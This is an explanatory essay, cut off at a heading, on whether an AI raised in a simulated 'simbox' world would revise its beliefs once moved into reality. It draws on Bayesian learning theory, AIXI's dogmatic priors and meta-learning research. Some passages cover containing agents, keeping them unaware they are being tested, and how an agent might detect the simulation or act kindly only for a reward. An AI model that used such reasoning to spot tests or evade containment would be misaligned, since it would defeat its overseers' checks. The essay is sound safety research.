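# Can a capable AI revise its beliefs when it moves from a simulation to the real world?

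## The question and the proposal it comes from

Engineers train and test many AI systems in simulated worlds before using them in the real one, because failures there are inexpensive and hurt nobody. Simulations differ from the real world, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design, so a system trained in one may carry false beliefs into the real world. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, have disagreed about whether a capable system would correct such beliefs.

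Suppose an AI agent has grown up in a simulated fantasy kingdom with farms, feuds and working magic, where nobody has ever built or imagined a computer. The agent does well there. Then its makers connect it to our world through cameras, a keyboard and the internet. Much of what it believes about matter and its own origins is now false, or true only of the simulation. The *transition* is the moment when such an agent begins to act in the real world. The agent might miss the transition and treat real people as characters in its old world. If it notices, it might behave well, or it might drop whatever good behaviour it had learned in the kingdom.

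### The simbox

The kingdom is an example of a *simbox* (short for simulation sandbox), a closed simulated world in which AI agents grow up and face tests without knowing that it is simulated. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on the online forum LessWrong, used the term in his 2022 proposal to build such worlds, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*.

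Cannell proposes to test agent designs more than individual agents. He wants to know how agents with a given architecture behave in a particular environment and mix of other agents, and to measure their general intelligence and altruism. By altruism he means how far an agent acts for the values of others, or for their "empowerment", roughly their future ability to get what they want. World designers would steer agents into situations where one agent's choice greatly affects the others. Panels of human judges, who could also inspect the agents' thoughts, would score the choice, and narrow AI systems would learn to predict those scores so that the method could scale. The judges' scores would stay outside the simulation so that agents could not learn to behave in ways that earn good scores.

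Cannell's simplest simbox could be a text adventure in which a large language model runs the world. The next step up would resemble *Minecraft*, and the most elaborate would look like *The Matrix* in a fantasy setting. In that last version, the test comes at the end of the story, when magic lets the winning agent either sacrifice its own life to resurrect and empower all the other agents, or sacrifice theirs to keep power forever. Cannell treats this as a proxy for the choice that a real superhuman AI might one day have over us. He also suggests copying the losers out of the simulation and asking them which winner's world they would rather come back to.

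Cannell includes magic in the simulation because he wants to test whether a design is capable of technological invention without giving untested agents our technology. A well-made system of magic gives the agents a hard puzzle worth solving, with counterparts of nuclear weapons and mind uploading, and lets a whole history of invention fit into a short simulation.

Cannell gives two reasons for keeping the agents ignorant of computers and simulations. The first is that an agent somewhat above human level might be hard to contain if it had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He gives more weight to the second, which is that this knowledge would spoil the test. An agent that thinks its life is a trial with a reward at the end has a selfish motive to act kindly, so the judges can't tell what it would do without that motive. They could inspect its mind at every important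 decision, but he expects that to be too expensive or too difficult.

He therefore worries less about agents waking up and hacking their way out, which he dismisses as "just bad sci-fi", than about agents inventing the wrong religion. Human cultures have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife with some kind of judgement. The designers would therefore have to write worlds whose inhabitants either have no such belief or believe in a judge who cares about matters unrelated to altruism. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism and the range of Greek philosophy.

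Besides lacking words and concepts such as "computation", simbox agents would have senses and habits of thought that developed in response to the simulation's physics, which need not resemble ours. An ordinary language model could not be one of these agents because it has learned from the internet, but it could at most run the simulated world around them.

Cannell also restricts what may leave the simbox. Agents generally begin and end their lives there, and for most of them he would let out a score and little else. The main export is what he calls the architectural prior, meaning the tendencies that an agent's design and learning rules give it before it has learned anything. In a later comment on *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, he explains that genes set a brain's architectural prior much as a small amount of Python code sets an artificial network's, while the capabilities come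 from computing power and data. Once engineers had used the simbox to find a design that reliably produces altruistic agents, they would train a new agent of that design in the real world. He estimates that the whole scheme would require about one additional training run.

Still, Cannell's plan allows for moving a whole mind, like that of the agent from the fantasy kingdom, as an exception. He reserves "full transfer" for agents whose promise is high enough relative to their risk. He says transfer learning, which means using what one network has learned to train another, might make the final run cheaper. He also speaks of aligned agents "graduating" from a simbox into our society.

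### The "first critical try"

The disagreement about updating came up in the comments on a later forum post, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* The poster cites two points from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. One is that people have to get alignment right the first time they operate a system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure kills everybody. The other is that whatever alignment they achieve under safe conditions must carry over to very different, dangerous conditions. The poster adds that software very rarely works on its first test.

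Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that the phrase also covers everyday acts. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. He ties the serious version of the problem to the first point at which AI systems could take over the world if they chose to. He also observes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time. They landed on the moon, for example, by first working in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one to learn from. A core part of the worry about AI, he says, is that people may be unable to do this with AI systems. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Sam Marks's complaint that the "first critical try" framing plays down what people can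 learn by trial and error from tries that are not critical.

A simbox is an attempt to build the lower-stakes setting. How much anyone can learn from it depends on how closely events inside resemble events outside. Its designers can watch an agent handle war, hunger and absolute power. But a simbox exists to prevent the agent from discovering that its world is a simulation, so if the designers then move the agent into our world, they won't have seen how it responds to that discovery.

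### The exchange

In the comments under the post, one participant proposes simulation as the answer to the problem, because it allows any number of critical tries without serious consequences. A sceptic replies that this works for small models but may fail for large ones, because some behaviour may appear only in large models and break conditions that the lessons from smaller ones relied on. The sceptic's example is a system that leaves its simulation and finds a "self-spot" in the world, a physical place where the system itself is located. The simulation contained no such place.

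The defender of simulation is not sure what this means, and points out that humans do not automatically know that their minds are physical processes in the world, since for much of history people believed in some form of mind/matter duality. The sceptic then asks what would happen if an AI read this very conversation, realised that it has a physical location and went looking for it. The defender answers that such an AI is already in the same world as we are, so either nobody ever trained it in a simulation or somebody let it out.

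The sceptic's main question is whether what an AI learns in a simulation still holds after it leaves. A designer might be able to build the simulation to guarantee that it does. But there could be "really deep fundamental" problems if the simulation leads the agents to believe in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world, and they later discover that the mind is part of that world.

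The defender replies that an AI powerful enough to be worrying might conceivably be unable to update on all the new evidence as it moves up a level, "but that seems pretty unlikely?" The defender adds that the main plan does not require moving memories or full models from the simulation to reality, because it mostly transfers the architectural prior.

The question mark is the defender's own, and the guess is made in passing, without an argument. The defender seems to rely more on the claim that only the design transfers, which, if true, makes the guess unnecessary. The guess also answers a slightly different question from the sceptic's, which was whether anything would go wrong when the agent moves from one domain to the other. The defender answered that the agent would probably be able to change its mind.

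Another critic in the thread argues that even a perfect design must be implemented correctly on the first critical try, and that if the agents in the simbox are themselves generally intelligent, keeping them in the box is also a first critical try. The reply to the second point is that an agent unaware of being in a simulation cannot escape from it, any more than we could escape from ours. That may be right, but it makes the safety of the test depend on the agent's ignorance, which the agent would have to overcome after the transition.

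### The cartoon world

One passage in Cannell's essay seems to conflict with the remark in the thread that it would be surprising if an agent failed to update on our world. To explain why simbox agents would not find out where they are, Cannell writes that an agent from a cartoon world would be able to see only a cartoon reality. It would have no more reason to accept our strangely rendered world as real than we would have to accept a world with four spatial dimensions. As he puts it, "The mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes." The passage and the remark are both used to defend the same plan, so it matters whether they are consistent.

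Part of the conflict disappears because the two passages describe an agent at different times. The cartoon passage comes from a discussion of containment and is mainly about an agent still inside the simulation, where it has no evidence of a world like ours. The remark in the thread is about an agent that has left and constantly receives new evidence. Similarly, a person who heard a lecture on four-dimensional space, or saw a short film of it, would sensibly go on believing in three dimensions, but would have very good reason to reconsider after a year of lifting objects out of sealed boxes without opening them, which a fourth dimension would make possible.

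Cannell holds that what a mind can do depends on what it has had the chance to learn. He says a von Neumann or an Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably a farmer. On this view, a simbox agent is not yet "powerful enough to be worrying" when it arrives in the real world. It would become so by absorbing our science and our internet, and it could hardly do that without learning what a computer is. That makes the remark in the thread nearly true by definition. But the remark is less reassuring than it first sounds, because it doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it is still catching up. Cannell also concedes that a superintelligence with about a civilisation's worth of computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from a single short lifetime in the simulation.

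The remaining question is whether the agent can perceive the real world. If the cartoon agent can see only cartoons, more evidence will not help it, because it cannot take the evidence in. But Cannell's description of brains counts against this strict reading. He says that without visual input, the modules that normally process vision can develop into a system for echolocation. In a later comment, he adds that people who gain their sight late do learn to see, which takes a good deal of experience but less time than infants need. However, he also holds that brain regions mature irreversibly and have limited plasticity afterwards. A grown cartoon agent might resemble the newly sighted person or an adult whose period of easy learning is over, depending on its design and on whether its makers leave its learning switched on.

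The two statements are compatible if "no reason to accept" describes the agent at the start and "would update" describes it after enough experience. They conflict for an agent whose senses and concepts stay fixed.

### The argument for expecting an update

Neither Cannell nor anyone in the thread explains why an update should be likely. Testing the claim requires an argument for it, and the four premises below are this report's own reconstruction of one. Some terms need defining first.

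An agent's *prior* for a hypothesis is the probability it gives that hypothesis before it sees the evidence in question. To *update* is to change one's probabilities in the light of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, ties these together, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

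odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the agent from the kingdom starts with odds of one to a million on the hypothesis that its old world was an artefact inside a larger one. It then finds evidence that is a thousand times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, such as a maker's log that describes its childhood in detail. The odds rise to one to a thousand. A second, independent observation of the same strength makes them even, and a third makes them a thousand to one in favour. Even a very sceptical agent can therefore change its mind quickly if the evidence is strong. The exception is an agent whose prior is exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

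The optimistic argument then runs as follows.

1. An AI capable enough to be dangerous must be able to learn from evidence in general, including evidence unlike anything in its training.
2. The agent can represent the truth about its situation, and it gives that truth some probability above zero.
3. The real world supplies observations that are much more probable if the agent has left the simulation than if it has not.
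4. Nothing in the agent's training favours keeping the old belief.

If all four hold, the agent should come to believe, after the transition and probably before long, that it has moved.

An AI that could outwit people across many fields would plausibly need to be a general learner, since it would be hard to outwit anyone in a world it could not learn about. This requirement is less plausible for every AI that could do harm, because a system with one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, might do a lot of damage while being badly wrong about where it is.

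The premise that the agent can represent the truth is in doubt in a simbox, because the designers try to deprive the agents of the concepts they would need. They might not succeed completely. In a footnote, Cannell remarks that Plato came vaguely close to the idea that our world is a simulation, and that some Gnostics believed in an early equivalent of it, all without computers. A simbox agent might likewise form the idea that somebody made its world and that there is another one outside it. That is a crude version of the truth, but it may be enough for the agent to update on evidence about it.

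In the fantasy case, the evidence that the agent has left the simulation looks overwhelming, since spells stop working, for example. But the more faithfully a simulation copies the real world, the closer the likelihood ratio of any ordinary observation comes to one, and an observation with a ratio of one doesn't change the agent's beliefs. Designers who want an agent's skills to carry over have a reason to make the simulation faithful, and doing so removes the signs the agent could use to tell that it has left.

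Training in a simbox could shape an agent's views about metaphysics indirectly, even though nobody would reward it for holding a particular view. An agent that spent its time wondering whether the kingdom was real would probably have starved or lost its wars, so the agents that survived may have a settled habit of assuming that the kingdom's rules apply everywhere.

The exchange in the thread mixes questions that these premises help to separate. The first is whether an agent *can* update, which depends on its ability to learn and on what it can represent. The second is whether it *will* update, which also depends on the evidence it meets and the habits it acquired in training. The third is whether updating would improve its *conduct*, which none of the four premises addresses. The agent from the kingdom might work out within a day that the people on its cameras are real, and still treat them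 just as it treated the villagers at home. Or it might conclude that the rules it kept in the kingdom applied only there.

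## What an ideal learner needs in order to change its mind

One premise of the optimistic argument is that the agent can represent the truth about its situation and gives that truth some probability above zero. An ideal Bayesian, a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly and has unlimited time and memory, is a natural test case for this premise. No real AI system is an ideal Bayesian, but if even an ideal learner can fail to update after the transition, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee an update.

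### Weak evidence and a prior of zero

In the earlier example, each observation was a thousand times more probable if the agent's old world was an artefact inside a larger one. Suppose instead that each observation is only twice as probable under that hypothesis, and the agent starts from the same odds of one to a million. Each observation then doubles the odds. Twenty observations multiply them by about a million, which makes them about even, and ten more bring them to about a thousand to one in favour.

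Weaker evidence delays the change far more than extra scepticism does. If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, an agent that starts at odds of one to a million needs 20 observations to reach even odds, and one that starts at one to a trillion needs 40. With a likelihood ratio of 1.01, the agent that starts at one to a million needs about 1,390. These figures assume that the observations are independent under each hypothesis, so twenty reports copied from one source count as a single observation.

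If a learner gives a hypothesis a prior probability of exactly zero, no number of observations can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving probability zero only to logical falsehoods and probability one only to logical truths. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland's assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, such as one in a million, because otherwise you would remain unconvinced even if astronauts brought the cheese back.

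Few agents would deliberately rule out a larger world, but an agent that cannot represent such a world gives it no probability without ever considering it. So the premise depends on the agent's *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds that it can represent and give some probability to.

### When forecasts come to match the world

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the forecasts of two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of events will converge, as long as neither observer is too opinionated. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

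We can apply the theorem to the transition by treating one observer as the agent and replacing the other with the true probabilities of events. The theorem's condition, which mathematicians call *absolute continuity*, then requires that any event to which the agent gives probability zero also has a true probability of zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, makes clear that this condition runs only one way. The agent may give some probability to events that cannot happen, and it may consider the truth extremely improbable.

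If the condition holds, then with probability one the agent's forecasts merge with the truth. This means that the largest gap between the agent's probability and the true one, across every event that might happen in the whole future, shrinks to zero over time.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio of the truth against the agent's forecasts. If the agent has not ruled out the truth, this ratio settles at a finite number above zero. Further observations then no longer favour the truth over the agent's forecasts, which is only possible if the two nearly agree.

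An agent meets the condition whenever it gives the true account of its world any positive weight. If that weight is one in a million, the agent gives every event at least a millionth of its true probability, so it can't give zero probability to anything that has a chance of happening. The second premise therefore guarantees absolute continuity, which the theorem requires. A much weaker condition would not be enough, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

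Philosophers use such results to answer the complaint that Bayesian probabilities are only personal opinion. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) describes their reply, which is that initial differences in opinion matter only for a time. The guess that a powerful AI would update as it enters our world applies much the same reasoning to a machine.

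Convergence can be slow, though. QuantEcon simulates two learners who watch the same coin tosses. One starts out expecting heads about one time in nine, the other about eight times in nine, and the coin's real bias comes from the range that the first learner considers likely. At the start, the gap between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Over 80 runs, it averages 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The gap closes most slowly when the coin lands heads fewer than four times in a thousand, because the second learner gave such coins almost no prior probability. The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and an agent in the real world can do a great deal while its beliefs are still converging.

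The condition is also stricter than it looks, but this matters little for the transition. Suppose a learner spreads its prior smoothly over every bias a coin could have, so that no single bias gets a positive probability. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, the learner gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 65%, even though that is certain to happen. Its forecasts of the infinite future therefore never merge with the truth. Yet its forecast of the next toss converges to 65%, which is all an agent needs for most purposes. A more troubling case arises in problems with infinitely many unknown quantities. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a learner in such problems can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still fail to converge on it.

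*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives newer, related results showing that either two forecasters' predictions become almost indistinguishable or at least one of the forecasters can be shown to be inadequate. This suggests that an agent's makers could compare its forecasts of everyday events with their own after it moves to the real world. If the forecasts keep differing, then the agent's, the makers' or both can be shown to be wrong.

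### A hypothesis class with every program in it

The theorem leaves open how the truth gets into the hypothesis class. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed including everything that a computer could compute. His ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the observations so far. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor forecasts the next observation by a weighted vote among these programs.

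Suppose that the observations are a sequence of bits, and that a program of *k* bits generates them. Define the predictor's error at each step as the probability that it gave to the bit that did not come. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the bound:

total error over the whole infinite sequence ≤ *k* × ln 2 + a constant

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the total for a program of 1,000 bits is at most about 693 plus the constant. Each time the predictor rates the wrong bit as more likely, it adds at least a half to this total, so this can happen at most about 1,386 times, plus a constant, however long the sequence runs. In 1978 Solomonoff extended the result to worlds that involve chance. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, if the observations follow any computable probability distribution,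 the predictor converges on that distribution with probability one.

This result is the best support in learning theory for the optimistic view. The hypothesis that the kingdom's rules hold for the first billion observations and our world's rules hold from then on is also a program. It is longer than the program for a kingdom that goes on forever, because it must also describe our world and the moment of the change. Describing the moment takes only about 30 bits, plus some overhead. The two programs make identical predictions for those billion observations, so the agent's experience in the kingdom, however long, is not evidence that the kingdom is all there is. When the spells stop working, the agent can immediately rule out the program for the everlasting kingdom, while programs that include a change remain.

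Keeping the idea of a computer out of the kingdom would not help the designers against such a learner, because its hypothesis class consists entirely of programs. Cannell's claim that a mind absorbs only the patterns it observes does not hold for this predictor, which assigns some prior probability to patterns it has never observed.

The constant in the bound depends on the programming language that the predictor uses to measure length. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that changing the language changes the number of errors by only a constant, but that if the shortest program for the truth has more bits than the agent's life has steps, the bound doesn't rule out an error at every step. An unlucky choice of language could therefore keep an agent wrong for its whole lifetime.

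The bound also applies only to sequences that are computable as a whole, whereas real observations mix predictable and unpredictable things. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that when the whole sequence is not computable, the errors at positions in a certain computable pattern can have an infinite sum. The squares of those errors still have a finite sum, so the errors shrink towards zero.

### Certain of the nearest wrong answer

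A narrower hypothesis class may leave out the truth, a condition called *misspecification*. A misspecified learner usually becomes more confident, even as evidence accumulates against all of its hypotheses.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a learner considers only two possible rates, 40% and 50%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, its odds are about 25,600 to one in favour of 50%. These results make the learner practically certain that the coin is fair, even though a fair coin would produce them less than once in 20,000 sets of 100 tosses.

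Bayes' rule leads to this because it only compares the hypotheses in the class with each other. Each heads is evidence for 50% over 40% and each tails is evidence against it, and this coin lands heads more often than tails. Both hypotheses predict badly, but that doesn't affect the comparison. A human statistician would notice the bad fit and look for a third hypothesis, but that hypothesis would be outside the learner's class.

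The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. It is the average, over observations that the truth generates, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the truth against the hypothesis. If the true chance of heads is *p* and the hypothesis puts it at *q*, then

divergence = *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

For the coin with 70% heads, the divergence is about 0.08 for the 50% hypothesis and about 0.18 for the 40% hypothesis, so the learner settles on 50%. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk, in 1966, as the first to study what happens to a Bayesian learner as observations accumulate without limit when none of its hypotheses is true. Berk showed that the learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification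 in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much richer hypothesis classes.

The hypothesis class of the agent from the kingdom might contain many theories about the kingdom and none about anything outside it. When spells fail after the transition, the agent compares the theories it has, such as that a curse has fallen on the province, that the gods are angry, or that the spell-books contain mistakes. It will grow more and more certain of whichever theory fits best. If that is the curse theory, the agent's behaviour might look like successful learning from outside, because the theory does predict failed spells better than the agent's old beliefs did.

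A learner can also exclude the truth from its hypotheses by assuming that the rules never change. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time for a million tosses, and then someone swaps it for one that lands heads 90% of the time. A learner that considers every possible bias but assumes the bias is fixed will estimate it as roughly the share of heads in all the tosses so far. After another million tosses, its estimate will have reached only 70%. For this learner, a long time in the simulation does entrench the old beliefs. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because its hypotheses include programs in which the rules change.

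An agent that acts can also influence which wrong answer it ends up with. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the learner's actions affect what it observes, and its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit what it observes under the mix of actions it has taken. An agent that spends its days farming in our world will settle on the theory of the kingdom that best explains farming, and it may never do the things that theory explains worst.

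### Using evidence and going to find it

The defender of simulation in the forum thread expected a powerful AI to be able to update on "all the new evidence". An agent could fail to do this by ignoring evidence it has, or by never seeking the evidence it lacks.

Under the *principle of total evidence*, a rational agent should base the probability of a hypothesis on all the relevant evidence available to it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out this requirement in 1950, and the formulation here is from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. The agent from the kingdom would violate the principle if it knew that spells had stopped working but ignored that fact when considering where it was.

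It is surprisingly hard to explain why anyone should follow the principle of using all the evidence they have. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells a puzzle that A. J. Ayer published in 1957, about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race, including the jockey. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so the theory doesn't explain why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

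I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Suppose the agent from the kingdom comes to a ravine and is 90% sure that magic works here. A flying spell is worth 10 to it if magic works and −40 if not, while building a bridge is worth 4 in either case. Without further evidence, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 from the spell, more than the 4 from the bridge, so it casts the spell. Now suppose it can first test whether magic works by trying a small, harmless spell at no cost. It will fly if the small spell works and build the bridge if not, so it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is 4.4 more than it expected without the test.

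Good's proof generalises this. An agent that looks before acting can choose the best act for each case it considers possible, while an agent that acts at once must choose a single act for all of them. Looking first therefore does at least as well on average, and the two do equally well only when one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. To cover Carnap's requirement as well, Good treated the evidence an agent already has as a record, and consulting that record as another observation. Torsell traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended Good's result to uncertain evidence.

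The proof needs conditions that are easy to overlook. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel for its suspense and so does better not to find out who the villain is. In another of its cases, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes with money according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window first. In both cases, looking does more than inform the choice. A simbox agent could be in a similar position if its overseers react to signs of curiosity about the outside world, because looking would then change what the agent could achieve afterwards.

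In Good's argument, the value of evidence also depends on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that gives zero probability to having left the kingdom expects to gain nothing from testing whether it has, because it is sure the result won't change what it should do. It would have no objection to a test with no downside, but even the slightest downside would be reason enough not to run it.

### The dogmatic prior

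An agent can obey Cromwell's rule and still avoid the evidence that would change its mind. Leike and Hutter show this for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. AIXI gives every computable environment a nonzero prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

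For any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. This prior puts most of its weight on one environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, that environment behaves exactly like a standard mixture of all computable environments. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to what Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is zero forever.

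While the agent obeys, the peculiar environment and the standard mixture assign the same probabilities to its observations, so nothing it observes changes its belief in hell. The prior depends on a small number ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent's probability for the peculiar environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. Disobedience can bring reward only in the remaining 1% or so of cases. If the greatest possible reward is 1, the expected reward from disobeying is under 0.01, so the agent keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience.

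A dogmatic AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it doesn't reliably learn what would happen if it acted differently. Leike and Hutter describe a bit-prediction game in which the dogmatic agent keeps following a policy that gets only every third bit right, though it could get half of them right by guessing at random.

A dogmatic prior prevents an update only when the agent would have to do something forbidden to get the evidence. In the kingdom, the dogma might be that the gods eternally burn anyone who asks a stranger where the world came from. After the transition, asking a passer-by could settle the matter, but the agent never asks. It would still get much of the evidence without asking, because its spells would fail and its cameras would show streets full of cars.

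Leike and Hutter built their prior to make a mathematical point, and they regard the programming languages behind it as unnatural. But they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. Leike and Hutter say that Bayesian agents in general can have this problem if their priors can be arbitrary. One exception they name is an agent that looks further and further ahead in a world where it can always get back to where it was. Hell cannot exist in such a world, but many mistakes in ours are permanent. A simulation could also produce the dogma without anyone designing it, if the kingdom harshly punished some kind of curiosity and the agent learned from experience to avoid it.

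The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp that does this. Its average performance over time eventually matches that of the best policy for its environment, but to achieve this it must take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The makers of a powerful AI are unlikely to want it to take such actions just after it moves to the real world.

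### What more capability would change

No real agent can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, because neither is computable. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the ideal solution as computable only in the limit, which means a machine can get closer to it with more computation but never finishes. How closely a trained neural network approximates a Bayesian learner is an empirical question, but no network can consider every program.

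A real agent also cannot draw every consequence of what it sees, whereas an ideal Bayesian knows immediately what each of its hypotheses implies about each observation. A real agent could have a photograph of our night sky, and all the astronomy it needs to work out that nobody in the kingdom could have seen such a sky, but not have done the calculation. Good's argument for consulting the record applies when consulting it uses almost no resources, but a real agent needs time and computing power to think.

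More capability helps here, because an agent that thinks faster and further will do the astronomy sooner and notice more of the faint signs that together shift the odds it assigns.

More computing power can't fix a prior of zero or a hypothesis class that lacks the truth. An agent that considers only 40% and 50% for the coin will reach the wrong answer sooner on a faster machine. To correct the mistake, it must be able to form new hypotheses when all the old ones predict badly. If the first premise is right and a dangerous AI has to be a general learner, it would probably have that ability. This is the best reason to think that a capable AI would have a broad hypothesis class, but it is not a proof.

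The dogmatic prior can persist with any amount of computing power, since AIXI has no limit on its computation. An optimist could reply that a dogmatic AIXI isn't capable in the relevant sense, so nobody would need to worry about it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with the wrong prior can score close to the minimum on this measure.

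Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can be constructed for any computable policy, including that of a brilliant scientist and strategist who never asks where the world came from. An AI with that prior would learn quickly about almost everything and would be dangerous by any ordinary standard. But if it had been trained in a simulation and then moved to the real world, and could detect the move only by asking where its world came from, it would never detect it.

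## Whether trained networks revise beliefs outside their training

The optimistic argument assumes that a dangerous AI must be able to learn from evidence in general, including evidence unlike anything in its training. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and researchers have measured how well some of them revise their beliefs.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its makers can revise its beliefs by training it further, which changes the weights. The network can also adapt to what it reads or observes during use while its weights stay the same, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a language model can read the definition of an invented word and then use the word correctly.

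Further training can in principle change any belief, and the change lasts. But the developers have to gather the data, decide what to reward and run the training, so the result depends on them as much as on the agent. Most systems in use have fixed weights between such updates. An agent with fixed weights would have to discover in context that it had left its simulation, and it would lose that discovery when the context ended unless it had saved a record.

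### How training can produce a Bayesian learner

In-context learning can emerge when engineers train a network on many different tasks. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained why learning of this kind should resemble Bayes' rule (*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*).

Suppose a factory makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads 70% of the time, and the other 30%. In each training episode, engineers pick a coin at random, toss it many times, and have a network predict each toss from the earlier ones. They never reveal which type of coin it is. After each toss, the network receives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty.

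1. The average penalty is smallest when the network's forecast after any run of tosses equals the share of training episodes with that run in which heads came next.
2. Among episodes that open with heads, 70% involve the coin that favours heads, because that coin opens with heads 70% of the time and the other only 30%.
3. In those episodes, the second toss lands heads with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A well-trained network therefore forecasts 58% after one heads. The same reasoning gives about 64% after two.
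4. An ideal Bayesian who considered both types of coin and started with even odds would make exactly the same forecasts.

The general rule has the same form:

best forecast = sum over all tasks of (probability of the task given the observations so far × probability of the next observation in that task)

The prior probability of each task in this sum is its frequency in training. Nobody has to teach the network Bayes' rule or give it a prior, because the penalty favours following the rule and the training distribution supplies the prior.

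Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, also at DeepMind, checked this in 2020 in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained networks with a memory on simple prediction and gambling tasks whose ideal Bayesian solutions were known. The networks behaved almost exactly like those solutions, and their internal states closely matched those of the solutions. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what sort of document it is reading, and they argue that it treats the examples in a prompt the same way.

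*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a growing body of work that interprets language models as approximate Bayesian learners. But the approximation is rough. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites findings that general-purpose models weigh evidence differently depending on where it appears in the text, and that reordering observations can change a model's forecasts when order should not matter.

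### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the trained network must now predict a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. An ideal Bayesian with the factory's prior would settle on 70%, the nearest answer in its hypothesis class, but the network might not. After a run of 100 heads, it might forecast 70%, 99% or 20%. Such a run would occur in about one in six quadrillion training episodes, so in practice training never penalised any response to it. Networks often extend a pattern sensibly beyond their training data, but that doesn't follow from the argument about the training penalty.

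The agent from the fantasy kingdom is in a similar position if magic worked in every episode of its training. Training has then shaped how it responds when a spell fails because the caster made a mistake, but not how it responds to a world where no spell works. Its designers could change this by training it in many kingdoms with different rules, where it does badly unless it first finds out which rules apply. Robotics engineers have used this method successfully.

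### Robots trained on varied physics

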